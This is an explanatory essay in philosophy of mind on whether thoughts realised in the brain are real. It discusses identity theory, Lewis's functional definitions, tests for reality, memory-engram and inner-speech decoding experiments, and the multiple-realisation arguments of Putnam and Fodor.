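# Whether physically realised thoughts are real

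## What a thought is, how a brain could realise it, and what "real" can mean

As far as anyone has found, people need a working brain to think, feel pain or hold beliefs. Philosophers call these conditions mental states. Many philosophers are physicalists, who hold that everything about a mind depends on physical facts about the body and its surroundings. If activity in a brain makes it the case that someone is thinking, is the thought real too, or is there only the activity? Brain science alone does not settle this. Philosophers have answered that the thought is the activity, that it is something further, that it is a pattern, that it is a convenient fiction, and that nobody has ever had a thought. They disagree partly about minds and partly because the words "thought" and "real" each have several senses.

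### Experience, concept and realisation

A man has a toothache. His experience is the pain as he feels it, throbbing, on the left and hard to think past. He and his dentist both use the concept of a toothache to describe his trouble. The dentist may never have had a toothache herself, and a teething baby has the pain without the concept. Physically, an infection has inflamed the pulp of a molar, nerve fibres in it fire, the trigeminal nerve carries the signals to the brainstem, and activity spreads from there to the thalamus and the cortex. If physicalists are right, some part of this activity makes it the case that he is in pain, and that part is the physical realisation of the pain.

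It is easy to confuse one of these with another. In *On What There Is* (1948), the American philosopher Quine invented an opponent, McX, who would never confuse the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon, since people can see the building but not the idea. Yet when pressed about the flying horse Pegasus, McX answers that Pegasus exists as an idea in people's minds. But people who deny that Pegasus exists are talking about a horse, not an idea. The same mistake is even easier to make about pain, because the experience of pain and the concept of pain both belong to the mind. Even if someone shows that the everyday concept of pain is muddled, a toothache may hurt just as much.

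Two concepts can also apply to one thing. "Evening Star" and "Morning Star" differ in meaning but name the same planet, and Quine remarks that some Babylonian had to watch the sky to discover this, because thinking about the meanings of the words would not have been enough. So the difference in meaning between "toothache" and any description of nerve cells doesn't settle whether they refer to one thing or two. Those who argue that experience is not physical also give other reasons.

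The thought that the sea is cold has the same three sides, but experience matters less to it. A woman at the water's edge may murmur a sentence in her mind or picture grey water as she thinks it, but it is that thought because of what it is about. This is one reason philosophers often treat belief and experience as separate problems.

Not all of them accept the separation. In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson describes a box with a round hole and a square hole, through which round and square shapes drop into different containers. The box sorts circles from squares, which people call a mental ability when they do it themselves. Strawson then asks whether a living creature would have a mental ability if it sorted the shapes by the light they reflect, using processes much like ours, but had no experience of any kind. He thinks the word "mental" is too loose for the question to have a single right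 answer, and proposes a stricter use in which only beings that can have experiences have mental states. He offers this as an intuition, not an argument. Anyone who accepts it has to settle something about experience before settling whether a thought is real. Other theorists see a continuum from the nervous system of a sea slug to human reflection, and think no line across it is worth drawing.

### Episodes, beliefs and contents

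The woman's thought at the water's edge is an episode that starts when a wave reaches her ankles and ends a second or two later. But she also believes that the sea is cold when she isn't thinking about it, even when she is asleep. This is a standing belief, a lasting condition that shows in what she would say and what she packs for the holiday. "Thought" can also mean the content, *that the sea is cold*, which her brother can think too.

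In *Der Gedanke* (1918), the German logician Frege used "thought" only for the content of thinking, and argued that this content is not mental. He called sensations, moods, wishes and the like "ideas". An idea needs an owner and has only one. Two people looking at the same meadow each have their own impression of green, and nobody else can have my pain. If the theorem of Pythagoras were an idea, each person would have their own theorem, and people could not work on the same questions in a shared science. Two people arguing over its truth would not contradict each other, because each would be talking about something different, like two men arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the one in his own pocket. Since people do contradict one another about geometry, Frege concluded that thoughts are neither ideas nor things in the outer world. He placed them in a "third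 realm", where they cannot be seen or touched but need no owner. On his view, the theorem was true before anyone discovered it.

Two thoughts can also be about the same thing and differ in content. In one of Frege's examples, a man misled by false reports accepts that Dr Lauben has suffered a wound but denies that Gustav Lauben has, because he does not know that they are the same person. A brain that realises these beliefs must therefore keep track of the doctor in two ways at once without connecting them.

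Frege admitted that the relation between timeless contents and living thinkers was obscure. In passages collected in *Demythologizing the Third Realm* (Rousse 2015), he says that grasping a thought is a mental process that happens in someone at some time, but that the thought itself is not mental. He called this process "perhaps the most mysterious of all". Rousse doubts that Frege meant the third realm as a place full of objects. On this reading, which Rousse shares with Thomas Ricketts and Wolfgang Carl, Frege was describing a difference in how people use language. I can contradict your assertion that the tree is over there, but if you sigh with contentment and I groan, neither of us has contradicted the other.

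Whether contents exist as abstract objects, as Frege held, is a different question from whether mental states are real. Quine rejected meanings as entities without concluding that people talk nonsense. Similarly, one can reject abstract contents and still hold that the woman believes the sea is cold. A follower of Frege can hold that the content would exist even if no brain had ever evolved. A brain could realise somebody's thinking of Pythagoras's theorem on a certain afternoon, or believing it for forty years, but nobody supposes that it realises the theorem itself.

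### From brain activity to thought

The most modest link between minds and brains is supervenience. In David Lewis's wording, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, it means "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, uses the example of a dollar bill. The picture on the bill supervenes on the ink, because anyone who copies the ink exactly also copies the picture. A perfect counterfeit has the same ink but is not a dollar, so being a dollar does not supervene on the ink alone. It also depends on who printed the bill and where. Mental states may or may not supervene on the brain alone. A person who sees a tree and a person who hallucinates one might have brains in exactly the same state, in which case the difference between seeing and hallucinating depends on the tree as well.

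Physicalists say that the mental supervenes on the physical and not the reverse, so two people can feel the same pain while the fine electrochemical detail in their brains differs. But supervenience is only a pattern in how facts vary together, and as Bennett stresses, stating the pattern does not explain it. For example, the truth of 2 + 2 = 4 trivially supervenes on whether Sara is wearing a black T-shirt, because it cannot change at all, but nobody would say that the T-shirt makes it true. Even dualists, who think that mental states or some of their properties are something over and above everything physical, can accept one version of supervenience. They can hold that strict laws of nature tie each of these states or properties to a state of the brain.

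Realisation is a stronger link and comes with an explanation. To be a doorstop is to do the job of holding a door open, so a brick that does this makes it the case that there is a doorstop in the room. Many philosophers think mental states have jobs in this sense. A state's job, or functional role, is its typical pattern of causes and effects. Bodily damage typically causes pain, which causes wincing, worry and a wish for the pain to stop. A belief that the sea is cold comes from wading in or hearing a friend complain, and together with a dislike of cold it keeps people on the beach. If lasting connections among the woman's nerve cells play this role, they realise her standing belief, and a brief burst of activity that draws on them could realise the episode. On this approach, the material matters only so far as it can do the job. Strawson cites Leiber, who takes the basic claim of cognitive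 science to be that "thinking is thinking whether realized in human neurology or microchips or whatever".

Someone who finds the brain state that does what a thought is supposed to do might conclude that the thought is nothing over and above that state, which is a reduction, or that there was never any thought, which is an elimination. People once took dew for a kind of fine rain. It turned out to be water that condenses from the air onto cold grass, but we still say that dew exists. When a child hears a monster under the bed and it turns out to be the pipes, we say that there was no monster. Both discoveries replace a bad explanation with a better one, but they differ in how much of the old description survives. Dew is still wet and still there in the morning, whereas pipes have none of the features that make something a monster. The boundary between reduction and elimination need not be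 sharp, which is one reason why philosophers who agree about the brain can disagree about whether they have explained beliefs or shown that there are none.

### What people test for when they call something real

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distrusted the bare statement that something is real. In *Criteria for being real* (2022), a blog post on David Chalmers's book *Reality+*, SelfAwarePatterns gives the natural reply, "A real what?" Santa Claus is not a real person but is a real character in stories. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gives another example in the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*. He says a robot kitten is a real object but not a real kitten. Even when the noun is specified, people mean different things by "real".

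Someone who calls a thing real may mean only that it exists. Quine approached existence by looking at sentences that contain "something" or "there is". Anyone who says that some dogs are white is committed to white dogs, but not to a further entity called whiteness. Anyone who says that some species can interbreed is committed to species, unless they can paraphrase the claim without mentioning them. For example, the claim that the average family has 1.8 children can be restated as the number of children divided by the number of families, so nobody has to believe that the average family exists. A psychologist who says there is a belief that many voters share, and that it explains how they vote, is therefore committed to the existence of beliefs until someone shows how to make the same point without them. Quine added that this shows only what a person's theory commits them to, while "what there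 is is another question". Answering that question requires choosing between theories, and Quine thought we choose much as physicists do, by looking for the simplest scheme that fits experience.

Others tie being real to having effects. In ISPR's *David Chalmers on VR and AI* (2019), another interview, Chalmers credits the philosopher Samuel Alexander with the slogan that to be real is to have causal powers, though the idea is as old as Plato. Frege wrote that something wholly inactive would be unreal for us, but that thoughts are not wholly inactive, because people grasp them, take them to be true, and act. Having effects is good evidence that something is real, but lacking them is weaker evidence that it isn't. Chalmers accepts that whatever has causal powers is real, and leaves room for numbers, and perhaps consciousness, to be real without any.

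A useful test of whether a mental state is real is whether it exists independently of anyone's judging that it does. This is a narrower version of the novelist Philip K. Dick's remark that reality is what does not go away when you stop believing in it. The test can't require independence from minds altogether, because a toothache depends on a mind simply by being a state of one. A baby's pain passes, since the baby makes no judgement that the pain exists and the parents may not have noticed it. A belief seems to pass too, since a man can distrust his brother for years before he or anyone else notices. Some philosophers would dispute this example because they tie having a belief so closely to what an interpreter would say.

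Scientists often want the things they study to form a natural kind, as well as to exist and have effects. Members of a natural kind share properties that make the category projectible, meaning that what holds of the members examined so far is a fair guide to the rest. Gold is a natural kind, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect the same of the next. "Weed" is a poor category by this standard. Weeds exist and ruin crops, but a botanist who studies dandelions learns little about bindweed, because what makes both plants weeds is that gardeners don't want them. Beliefs might turn out to be like gold or like weeds, and a person who says that beliefs "aren't real" may mean only that they don't form a natural kind.

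On a stricter view, only what is fundamental is real. Chalmers reports a reviewer who dismissed virtual reality because it is not part of the base level of the universe, and replies, "I don't see why that has to be true". Nerve cells and teeth are not fundamental, so anyone who says for this reason that only the brain activity is real, and not the thought, would have to deny that the brain activity is real too.

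Finally, people call a thing real when it is as it seems. A mirage isn't real in this sense, because it looks like water and there is no water. A toothache can differ much less from how it seems. Many people think it can't differ at all, but illusionists think it can.

These tests can give different results for the same thing, even outside debates about the mind. Money has enormous effects, and economists could not do without it, but it would stop being money if everybody stopped treating it as money. Few people conclude from this that money is not real. A rainbow does not depend on anyone's opinion, and a camera records it at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun. Yet it looks like a coloured arch standing over a field, when there are only drops and sunlight, and a different set of drops for each observer. The centre of gravity of a metal ring lies in the middle, where there is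 no metal. Engineers calculate with such points every day, and a lorry topples once the vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its wheels, regardless of what anyone thinks. It is much less clear that the point itself pushes anything. Daniel Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity for this reason.

Koch, in *Chalmers on virtual reality*, gives a reason not to judge whether something is real by counting how many criteria it meets. Chalmers uses five criteria: existence, causal power, independence of minds, being as it seems, and being a genuine instance of the kind in question. He holds that objects in ordinary virtual worlds count as real because they meet all but the last. Koch asks us to imagine people in costume acting out *The Lord of the Rings*. The man playing Gandalf exists, affects the others, does not vanish when bystanders look away, and deceives no adult.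 He meets the same four criteria as the virtual objects, but he is not Gandalf.

The example bears on thoughts more closely than on virtual objects. Everyone in the dispute agrees that the brain activity exists and has effects. They disagree about whether it really is a thought, as the brick really is a doorstop, or whether we only have it play the part of one, as an actor plays Gandalf. The brick is a doorstop because it does a doorstop's job, whereas no amount of acting makes someone Gandalf. If believing that the sea is cold is just being in a state with the right causes and effects, then a brain state with those causes and effects is a real belief. It is easier to accept that the right causes and effects are all there is to a belief than that they are all there is to a pain.

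The main positions differ over that condition and also over which test matters most.

| Position | What its defenders hold | Test on which it chiefly relies |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Mental states, or some of their properties, are something over and above everything physical. | It is fundamental, and experience is as it seems |
| Identity theory | Types of mental state are types of brain state. | It causes something: whatever the brain state causes, the mental state causes |
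| Nonreductive physicalism | Mental properties depend wholly on physical ones but are not identical with them. | Our best theories, psychology included, cannot do without it |
| Pattern realism | Beliefs are patterns in what people do, and they support good predictions. | It is there to find, whether or not anyone has noticed it |
| Non-realism | It is often true that people have beliefs, but beliefs are not real in any weightier sense. | It is a natural kind with effects of its own (beliefs fail) |
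| Eliminativism | There are no beliefs, and a mature science of the brain will replace talk of them. | Our best theories cannot do without it (beliefs fail) |
| Illusionism | Experiences seem to have special felt properties and have none. | It is as it seems (the felt properties fail) |

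## Identifying a thought with a brain process

Identity theorists argue that a thought is real because it is a brain process, and brain processes are real. Whether this argument works depends on what "is" means in "a thought is a brain process" and on what could show that claim to be true.

### Lightning and electric charge

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place distinguished two uses of "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle", we use it to give a definition, and anyone who understands both expressions can see that the statement is true. In "his table is an old packing case", we use it to describe what the table is made of. The meanings of "table" and "packing case" are unrelated, so we have to look at the table to find out whether the statement is true. Place suspected that philosophers who denied that consciousness could be a brain process had confused these two uses.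 They noticed that a man could, without contradiction, be supposed to feel pain while nothing happens inside his skull, and inferred that pain must be something other than brain activity, but the same reasoning would imply that no table could be a packing case.

Place's main example was lightning. However closely people watch a flash, they never see electric charges, just as nobody who attends to a toothache notices nerve impulses. Physicists nevertheless count the flash and the discharge as one event. Place argued that we treat two sets of observations as observations of one event when the scientific account directly explains what the ordinary observer reports. Charges moving through the air produce the kind of light that leads people to report a flash. Constant correlation is not enough, because the tides vary with the phases of the moon and nobody treats the two as one event. To establish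 that a toothache is a brain process, a physiologist would have to use that process to explain why the patient describes his pain as he does.

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, used the same lightning example but defined "is" more exactly, as strict identity, the sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5. The electrical discharge is the lightning itself, whereas a burglar only explains a footprint. Discovering this did not make lightning any less real. It still splits trees, and people were right to shelter from it before they knew anything about electricity. Likewise, if a toothache is strictly identical with some activity in the brain, it is exactly as real as that activity.

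Place accepted that believing and wanting are dispositions to behave in certain ways. He claimed identity with brain processes only for what that account leaves out, such as pains, dreams and mental images. On his view, the standing belief of the woman at the water's edge is a readiness to act, while the sentence she murmurs to herself and her image of grey water are brain processes. David Lewis later covered both kinds of mental state with one argument.

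### Knowing a thought without knowing the brain

Much of Smart's paper replies to objections. One is that reports of aches can't be about brain processes, because a peasant who has never heard of neurons can describe his aches perfectly well, and so could Aristotle, who believed that the brain cools the body. Smart answers that people talked about lightning for millennia without knowing that it was electrical. Similarly, Frege's man could talk about Dr Lauben without knowing that he was Gustav Lauben.

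Smart found another objection harder to answer, and he thought it came from the philosopher Max Black. According to this objection, even if there is only one event with two descriptions, a person who picks it out by the everyday description must rely on some feature of it, such as its throbbing or its yellowness. If the physical description includes no such feature, the event may be physical but it has a nonphysical property, so dualism is still true of properties.

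Smart replied that a man who reports seeing a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on that is like what goes on when he is awake, has his eyes open and really sees an orange in good light. Smart called phrases such as "something is going on" topic-neutral, because they leave open whether it is going on in brain tissue, a gas or a soul. Similarly, "someone is in the room" can be true because the doctor is there, even if the speaker has never heard of doctors. The "someone" is then the doctor, not a second person. One could treat the woman's silent sentence the same way, as something going on in her that is like what goes on when she says aloud that the sea is cold.

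This works only if people can report that two things are alike without being able to say how. They seem able to do this with family resemblances, but Smart wasn't sure, so he regarded this objection as the strongest he faced. Nearly half a century later, Smart (2006) still considered topic-neutrality vital to the identity theory, because without it the theorist is left with nonphysical properties.

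Another objection is that an after-image cannot be a brain process, because a brain process has a location in physical space and an after-image does not. Smart replied that he was identifying the brain process with the experience of having the image, and that strictly speaking there is no image. So a surgeon who sees nothing orange in the brain of someone having an orange after-image has not overlooked anything. Place called the mistake behind this objection the phenomenological fallacy, which is to suppose that someone who describes how things look to him is describing objects on a screen inside his head.

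It still sounds odd to say that the woman's thought is five centimetres behind her forehead. Smart accepted that calling an experience swift or circular does not yet mean anything, and suggested that we could adopt a convention that gives it a meaning. The oddness shows that people never needed to talk this way, which is weak evidence that thoughts have no location.

### From the role to what fills it

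Smart thought the known facts fitted both the view that sensations are brain processes and the view that they only accompany them, and he chose the first because it was simpler. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, argued that science could leave us no choice. His argument has three lines:

1. Pain is the state that fills functional role R (by the meaning of "pain").
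2. Brain state N is the state that fills role R (by physiology).
3. Therefore pain is brain state N.

Lewis explained the reasoning with a detective story. A detective announces to a group of listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and Z took a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard these names before, and they learn what the names mean from the parts X, Y and Z play in the story. Suppose they then discover that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other three people. It follows from what they know that X is Plum, so they don't need to assume it for the sake of a simpler theory.

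Lewis proposed that everyday talk about minds works like the detective's story. To find out what mental words mean, we would collect the platitudes that everybody knows about what causes mental states and what those states cause. The full list would be enormous, but a toy version with two mental words is enough to show the steps:

*Inflamed teeth tend to cause pain. Pain tends to cause worry. Pain and worry together tend to send people to the dentist.*

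Call this little theory T(pain, worry). Now replace the mental words with variables. Inflamed teeth tend to cause x, x tends to cause y, and x and y together tend to send people to the dentist. This is T(x, y), and it contains no mental words. We can then define both words at once:

(pain, worry) = the one pair (x, y) such that T(x, y).

The definition explains pain and worry partly in terms of each other, but it isn't circular, because it also ties them to teeth and dentists, which can be described without mentioning either state. Suppose a physiologist finds that inflamed teeth cause brain activity N1, that N1 causes N2, and that N1 and N2 together start the movements that take people to the dentist. If no other pair of states has these causes and effects, pain is N1 and worry is N2.

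The same method applies to the belief that the sea is cold, but there are endlessly many things to believe, and Lewis did not want a separate name for each belief. He treated belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, as temperature relates objects to numbers. The platitudes would then be general, such as that people who see that something is so tend to believe it.

Both premises are open to dispute. Saul Kripke rejected the first because he thought "pain" names a feeling, not whatever fills a causal role. The second requires physiologists to identify the brain state that fills the role, which they cannot yet do for any human belief. If different brain states fill the role in different creatures, the conclusion may also hold only for one species or even one person, as Lewis accepted.

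### Explaining pain or abolishing it

Lewis let a mental word apply to whatever comes near enough to fitting the platitudes, even if nothing fills the role exactly. If the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, his story isn't strictly true of anyone, but his listeners will still conclude that Y is Peacock. If nothing comes near enough, the word names nothing, so Lewis thought that there would be no pain unless most of what everybody knows about pain were true.

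In intermediate cases, there may be no right answer about whether a term refers to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston called one gas "dephlogisticated air". Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, supposed that it was indeterminate whether they were referring to oxygen or to nothing.

Early materialists were often unclear about whether mental states exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, they sometimes said that there are only brain states, and sometimes that mental states exist and are brain states. Richard Rorty appeared to say both in a single 1965 article. Two years earlier, Paul Feyerabend had argued that the everyday concept of a mental state is the concept of something nonphysical, so any kind of materialism implies that there are no mental states. In *Word and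 Object* (1960), Quine asked whether physicalists deny that pain exists or offer a theory of it, and concluded that there was no real difference.

Quine had a point when he questioned whether identifying mental states with physical states differs from denying that mental states exist. Two neurologists might agree on every physical fact about a man's toothache, yet one says that she has discovered what toothaches are, while the other says that there are no toothaches and writes "N1" in his notes instead. If he also writes that N1 kept the patient awake, that it was worse on Tuesday and that aspirin relieved it, he has only replaced the word "toothache".

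William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that materialists can't say both that toothaches are brain states and that there are no toothaches, since mental words either refer to something real or they don't. As with the dew and the monster under the bed, the two positions differ in whether the old claims stay true. If toothaches are brain states, it is still true that the toothache kept the man awake, and so is most of what people have always said about toothaches, whereas if there are no toothaches, all of that is false. By this test the second neurologist has reduced toothaches to brain states, whatever he says. He would have eliminated them only if N1 did hardly any of what people think toothaches do. Paul Churchland later argued that beliefs will fail a test of this kind.

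By this test, Feyerabend would need to prove that people who say "my tooth hurts" are claiming that something nonphysical is happening. The discovery that only brain activity is happening would then make their claim false. Smart holds that such reports leave open whether the pain is physical, in which case the discovery would not make them false. Smart's reading seems better, because children say that their teeth hurt long before they have any view about what pain is made of.

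A philosopher can also reduce one thing while eliminating another that goes with it. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, Lewis (1983) accepts that pain is a feeling and that there is something it is like to hold a hand in a flame. Some of his opponents said that someone who tastes Vegemite, a yeast spread, for the first time gains a special kind of information that no science lesson could have supplied. Lewis accepts that the person experiences the taste but denies that there is any such information. He thinks the person gains abilities, such as being able to recognise and imagine the taste.

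### A false memory in mice

To support Lewis's second premise, scientists have to find out which brain states fill a role, and some of the most direct work on this concerns memory in mice. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) labelled the brain cells that were active in mice at a chosen time. They used a virus to give cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, a gene for a light-sensitive protein. A cell made the protein only if it was active while the mouse's food did not contain the drug doxycycline. The researchers removed the drug, let the mice explore box A, then put the drug back. From then on, blue light from an implanted fibre could switch on the cells that had been active in box A.

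The next day the mice received foot shocks in a different box, B, while the light switched on their box A cells. When they returned to box A, where nothing bad had happened to them, they froze in fear. They froze no more than usual in a third box, C. The eight mice in this group were compared with six controls that carried a fluorescent marker but not the light-sensitive protein, and the controls did not show the effect. The result held in a larger experiment with 11 mice in the main group, 12 with only the marker, and nine that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. When the researchers labelled cells from box C instead, the mice froze in box C and not in box A. In a fourth box, switching on the labelled cells was enough to make mice from the main group freeze about 25 per cent of the time.

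The researchers switched these cells on and changed how the mice behaved in one particular place, whereas only recording the cells would have left open the possibility that their activity merely accompanied the memory. The labelled cells therefore do part of what a memory of box A is supposed to do. They became active because the mouse explored the box, they could become linked to a shock, and they later affected what the mouse did there.

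Later experimenters used the method on memories that no longer affected behaviour. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled cells while 17-day-old mice explored a box. Mice normally lose memories from that age. When the mice were 63 days old, the researchers activated the labelled cells while giving the mice shocks in another box, and the mice then froze in the box from their infancy. In *Creating true and false memories from forgotten information in Drosophila* (2026), fruit flies recovered a forgotten memory after repeated reminders. So whatever realises a memory can apparently persist for a time without any noticeable effect, as one would also expect of the brain state behind a standing belief.

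It is less clear which brain state that is. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) labelled cells in CA1, another part of the hippocampus, while mice were avoiding the place in an arena where they had received shocks. Two weeks later, in a harmless arena, shining light on those cells made seven mice tend to avoid the corresponding place. Four mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no such tendency, nor did six whose cells had been labelled in the harmless arena. But in mice running on a track, the light raised the firing of 22 per cent of labelled cells and 19 per cent of unlabelled ones, and cells that normally fire in particular places went on doing so. The light seems to have triggered the network's own patterns of activity. The memory may therefore be a pattern across the network,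 which stimulating the labelled cells only triggers.

Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, point out that researchers in all such work infer memory from behaviour. They think interventions on cells are indispensable for finding causes but unlikely to explain memory by themselves. The range of behaviour is also narrow, since the main principles in this field come almost exclusively from studies of fear (*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, 2026). A mouse that freezes may be remembering the box or may just be afraid there, and it cannot report which.

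### Silent speech in people

Researchers can ask people what they are thinking, and some people think in words. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people with severe speech impairments. Three had the motor neurone disease ALS and one had had a stroke. The participants tried to say seven short words, or only imagined saying them. For one woman, a decoder identified 72.6 per cent of the words from the recordings when she imagined the movements of speaking, and 97.9 per cent when she tried to say them aloud. Random guessing would be right 14.3 per cent of the time.

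Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a computer decoded them in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. Two of them also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and the rates ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

The researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, without instructions to count in words, and the decoder's numbers rose as each trial went on. When the researchers asked people to think freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced mostly gibberish.

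When people said a word inwardly, their brain activity was a weaker version of the activity that occurred when they tried to say it aloud. Followers of Smart have to suppose that people notice a likeness between inner and outer speech without being able to say what it is. The finding is useful to them because physiologists can now describe one way the two are alike.

Decoding also gives more than a bare correlation between thinking and brain activity. The activity differs from word to word reliably enough for a computer to work out whole sentences from it. But the computer mainly works out how the words sound. Kunz and colleagues trained their sentence decoder on speech sounds and used a language model to assemble them into words. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt and colleagues (2024) recorded from a different part of the cortex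 while two people silently said six real words and two invented ones. Their decoder was right 79 per cent of the time for one person and 23 per cent for the other, where chance was 12.5 per cent. The cells responded to both the real words and the invented ones, which have a sound but no meaning. An actor could silently rehearse "the sea is cold" in a language he doesn't know, and a decoder of this kind could get every word right even though he wasn't thinking about the sea.

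The decoding studies also do not show what causes what, because the researchers recorded the activity and did not change it. The mouse experiments do show causes, but only of behaviour. Even an experiment that combined the strengths of both would not prove that thoughts are brain processes, because a dualist who believes that strict laws link brain states to experiences also expects the mice to freeze and the words to appear on the screen.

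Smart thought that experiments could show that sensations are correlated with the brain rather than the heart or the liver, but that no conceivable experiment could decide between materialism and the view that experiences are nonphysical by-products of the brain. He compared this second view to that of Philip Gosse, a Victorian naturalist who held that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No fossil could refute Gosse, but his theory leaves millions of facts unexplained. Smart thought that laws connecting billions of neurons to a single ache would be just as hard to believe. He said that the comparison is fair only if nothing else supports dualism. Many dualists think that what experience is like supports it.

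### Whether nerve activity can be about anything

In *Against Neural Philosophy Of Mind* (2020), Tallis argues that no brain process could be a thought, whatever experiments show. A woman's thought might be about the sea, for example, and it is either true or false. It can conflict with what her brother thinks, and she can have good or bad reasons for it. Nerve impulses, by contrast, "just happen", Tallis says. Even a brain process that copied the sea would not be about the sea, just as a puddle that reflects a cloud does not refer to the cloud.

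Tallis supports his argument with the thought that *this thought is electrochemical activity, because every thought is*. To think this is to refer to that very thought and to all thoughts, and to consider a possibility that might not be the case. Tallis holds that physical events have none of these features, because they are only particular and actual. He concludes that if materialism were true, no philosopher could think it was.

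Some of this repeats the inference that Place rejected. We can describe nerve activity in terms of voltages without mentioning truth, but it doesn't follow that the activity cannot be a true thought. A chemist can likewise describe the ink on a page without mentioning truth, though the ink may form a true sentence. Tallis could fairly answer that ink means something only because people read it, whereas a thought's meaning cannot depend on a reader. The example shows that a physical thing can be true, but not that it can be true independently of a mind.

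Physicalists therefore need to explain where the aboutness comes from, and most would not look for it in a single impulse. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* explains, they can accept that an apparatus is more than a jumble of its parts. For example, no component of a radio can pick up a broadcast alone. Tallis attacks a similar argument by John Searle, who pointed out that water is slippery although no molecule of water is. Tallis replies that we get from molecules to slippery water only by changing the scale of our attention, and that attention presupposes consciousness. This seems wrong about water, since people slip on wet stone without attending to it at any scale.

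Lewis offered a more specific account, which addresses the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the facts about him as a physical system (*Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, 1983). *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker, 2004) gives the rough idea of his solution, which is that the correct interpretation of everything a person holds is the admissible one that comes closest to making it all true. On this account, the woman's brain state is about the sea because interpreting it that way, as part of a whole system of states, makes the system best fit her surroundings. This doesn't require a proposition to be found among her neurons, just as a bath can be at 38 degrees without containing the number 38.

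The mice are a simpler case. A mouse that has learned where the shocks come is safer if its brain keeps track of the right box, whereas the match between the puddle's reflection and the cloud has no effect on the puddle. The mice that froze in box A had in some sense got the wrong box. Tallis answers cases like this by saying that a gazelle's terror does not place the lion in a system of categories, alongside the tiger and under "animal". On his view, a mouse's fear is presumably not the judgement that box A is dangerous. If he is right, physicalists have at most explained a primitive kind of error, and must still explain how a brain gets from there to a thought about all thoughts. The speech decoders don't help with this, since they can work without the meaning.

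Tallis has not shown that such an explanation is impossible. He mostly argues that it is hard to imagine how nerve activity could refer to anything, and people once found it just as hard to imagine how lightning could be electrical. But his demand for an explanation is fair by Place's own standard, which requires the scientific account to explain what people ordinarily report. When people report a thought, they usually begin with what it is about.

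## The same thought in physically different brains

If a thought is a type of brain process, as the identity theory holds, then every creature that has the thought must have that process in its brain. Octopuses make this hard to believe. An octopus has around 500 million nerve cells, most of them in its arms, and the last ancestor it shared with us lived more than 500 million years ago, yet it seems to get hungry much as we do. Many philosophers conclude that physically different states can realise the same type of mental state, a claim known as multiple realisation. It has probably turned more philosophers against the identity theory than any other claim.

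### Hunger in an octopus

Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, pointed out that an identity theorist must find one physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theorist needs such a state for every other psychological condition too, so a single counterexample would be enough to refute the theory, and Putnam thought that hunger in mammals and octopuses would very probably be one. He admitted that evolution might have produced the same brain state twice, just as octopuses and mammals evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cell. But he thought it ambitious to expect this for every psychological state.

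Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from mental states to the laws of psychology. Together the two arguments run as follows:

1. An octopus and a human being can both be hungry.
2. The physical state that realises hunger in the octopus is of a different type from the one that realises it in the human.
3. If hunger were identical with one type of physical state, every hungry creature would be in a state of that type.
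4. Therefore hunger is not identical with any type of physical state.
5. To reduce a law of psychology to laws of neuroscience, we would have to match each psychological kind in the law with a single neuroscientific kind.
6. Hunger matches only a list of unlike states joined by "or", and such a list is not a kind. The same goes for other psychological kinds.
7. Therefore the laws of psychology do not reduce to the laws of neuroscience.

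Fodor defended the sixth step with an example. It is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and another law that friction produces heat. It doesn't follow that there is a law by which sunlight-or-friction produces carbohydrates-or-heat.

Fodor's main example of a science with its own kinds was economics. According to Gresham's law, bad money drives out good. People have paid one another with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques, and if the law is true, it covers all of them. But these payments have very little in common physically. Fodor thought it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if monetary exchanges matched a kind in physics.

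Fodor was not a dualist. He accepted that every particular case of hunger is some physical event, and denied only that psychologists and physicists sort these events into the same classes. If he was right, we would need psychology even if we had a complete neuroscience, because hungry creatures resemble one another in ways that their nerve cells do not, and neuroscience alone would lack a category that supports good predictions. Hunger would then be real in the sense that it is a natural kind, as well as in the sense that it exists.

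### Identities for one species at a time

David Lewis rejected the third step. In a 1969 review of Putnam's paper, he compared pain to the winning number in a lottery. There can be only one winning number and yet a different one each week, because the phrase refers to a number relative to a particular draw. Lewis thought that "pain" similarly refers to whatever fills the role of pain in a particular kind of creature. He later imagined a Martian whose pain is the inflation of many small cavities in its feet. On his view, pain in humans would be strictly identical with a brain state, and pain in Martians with the inflation of these cavities.

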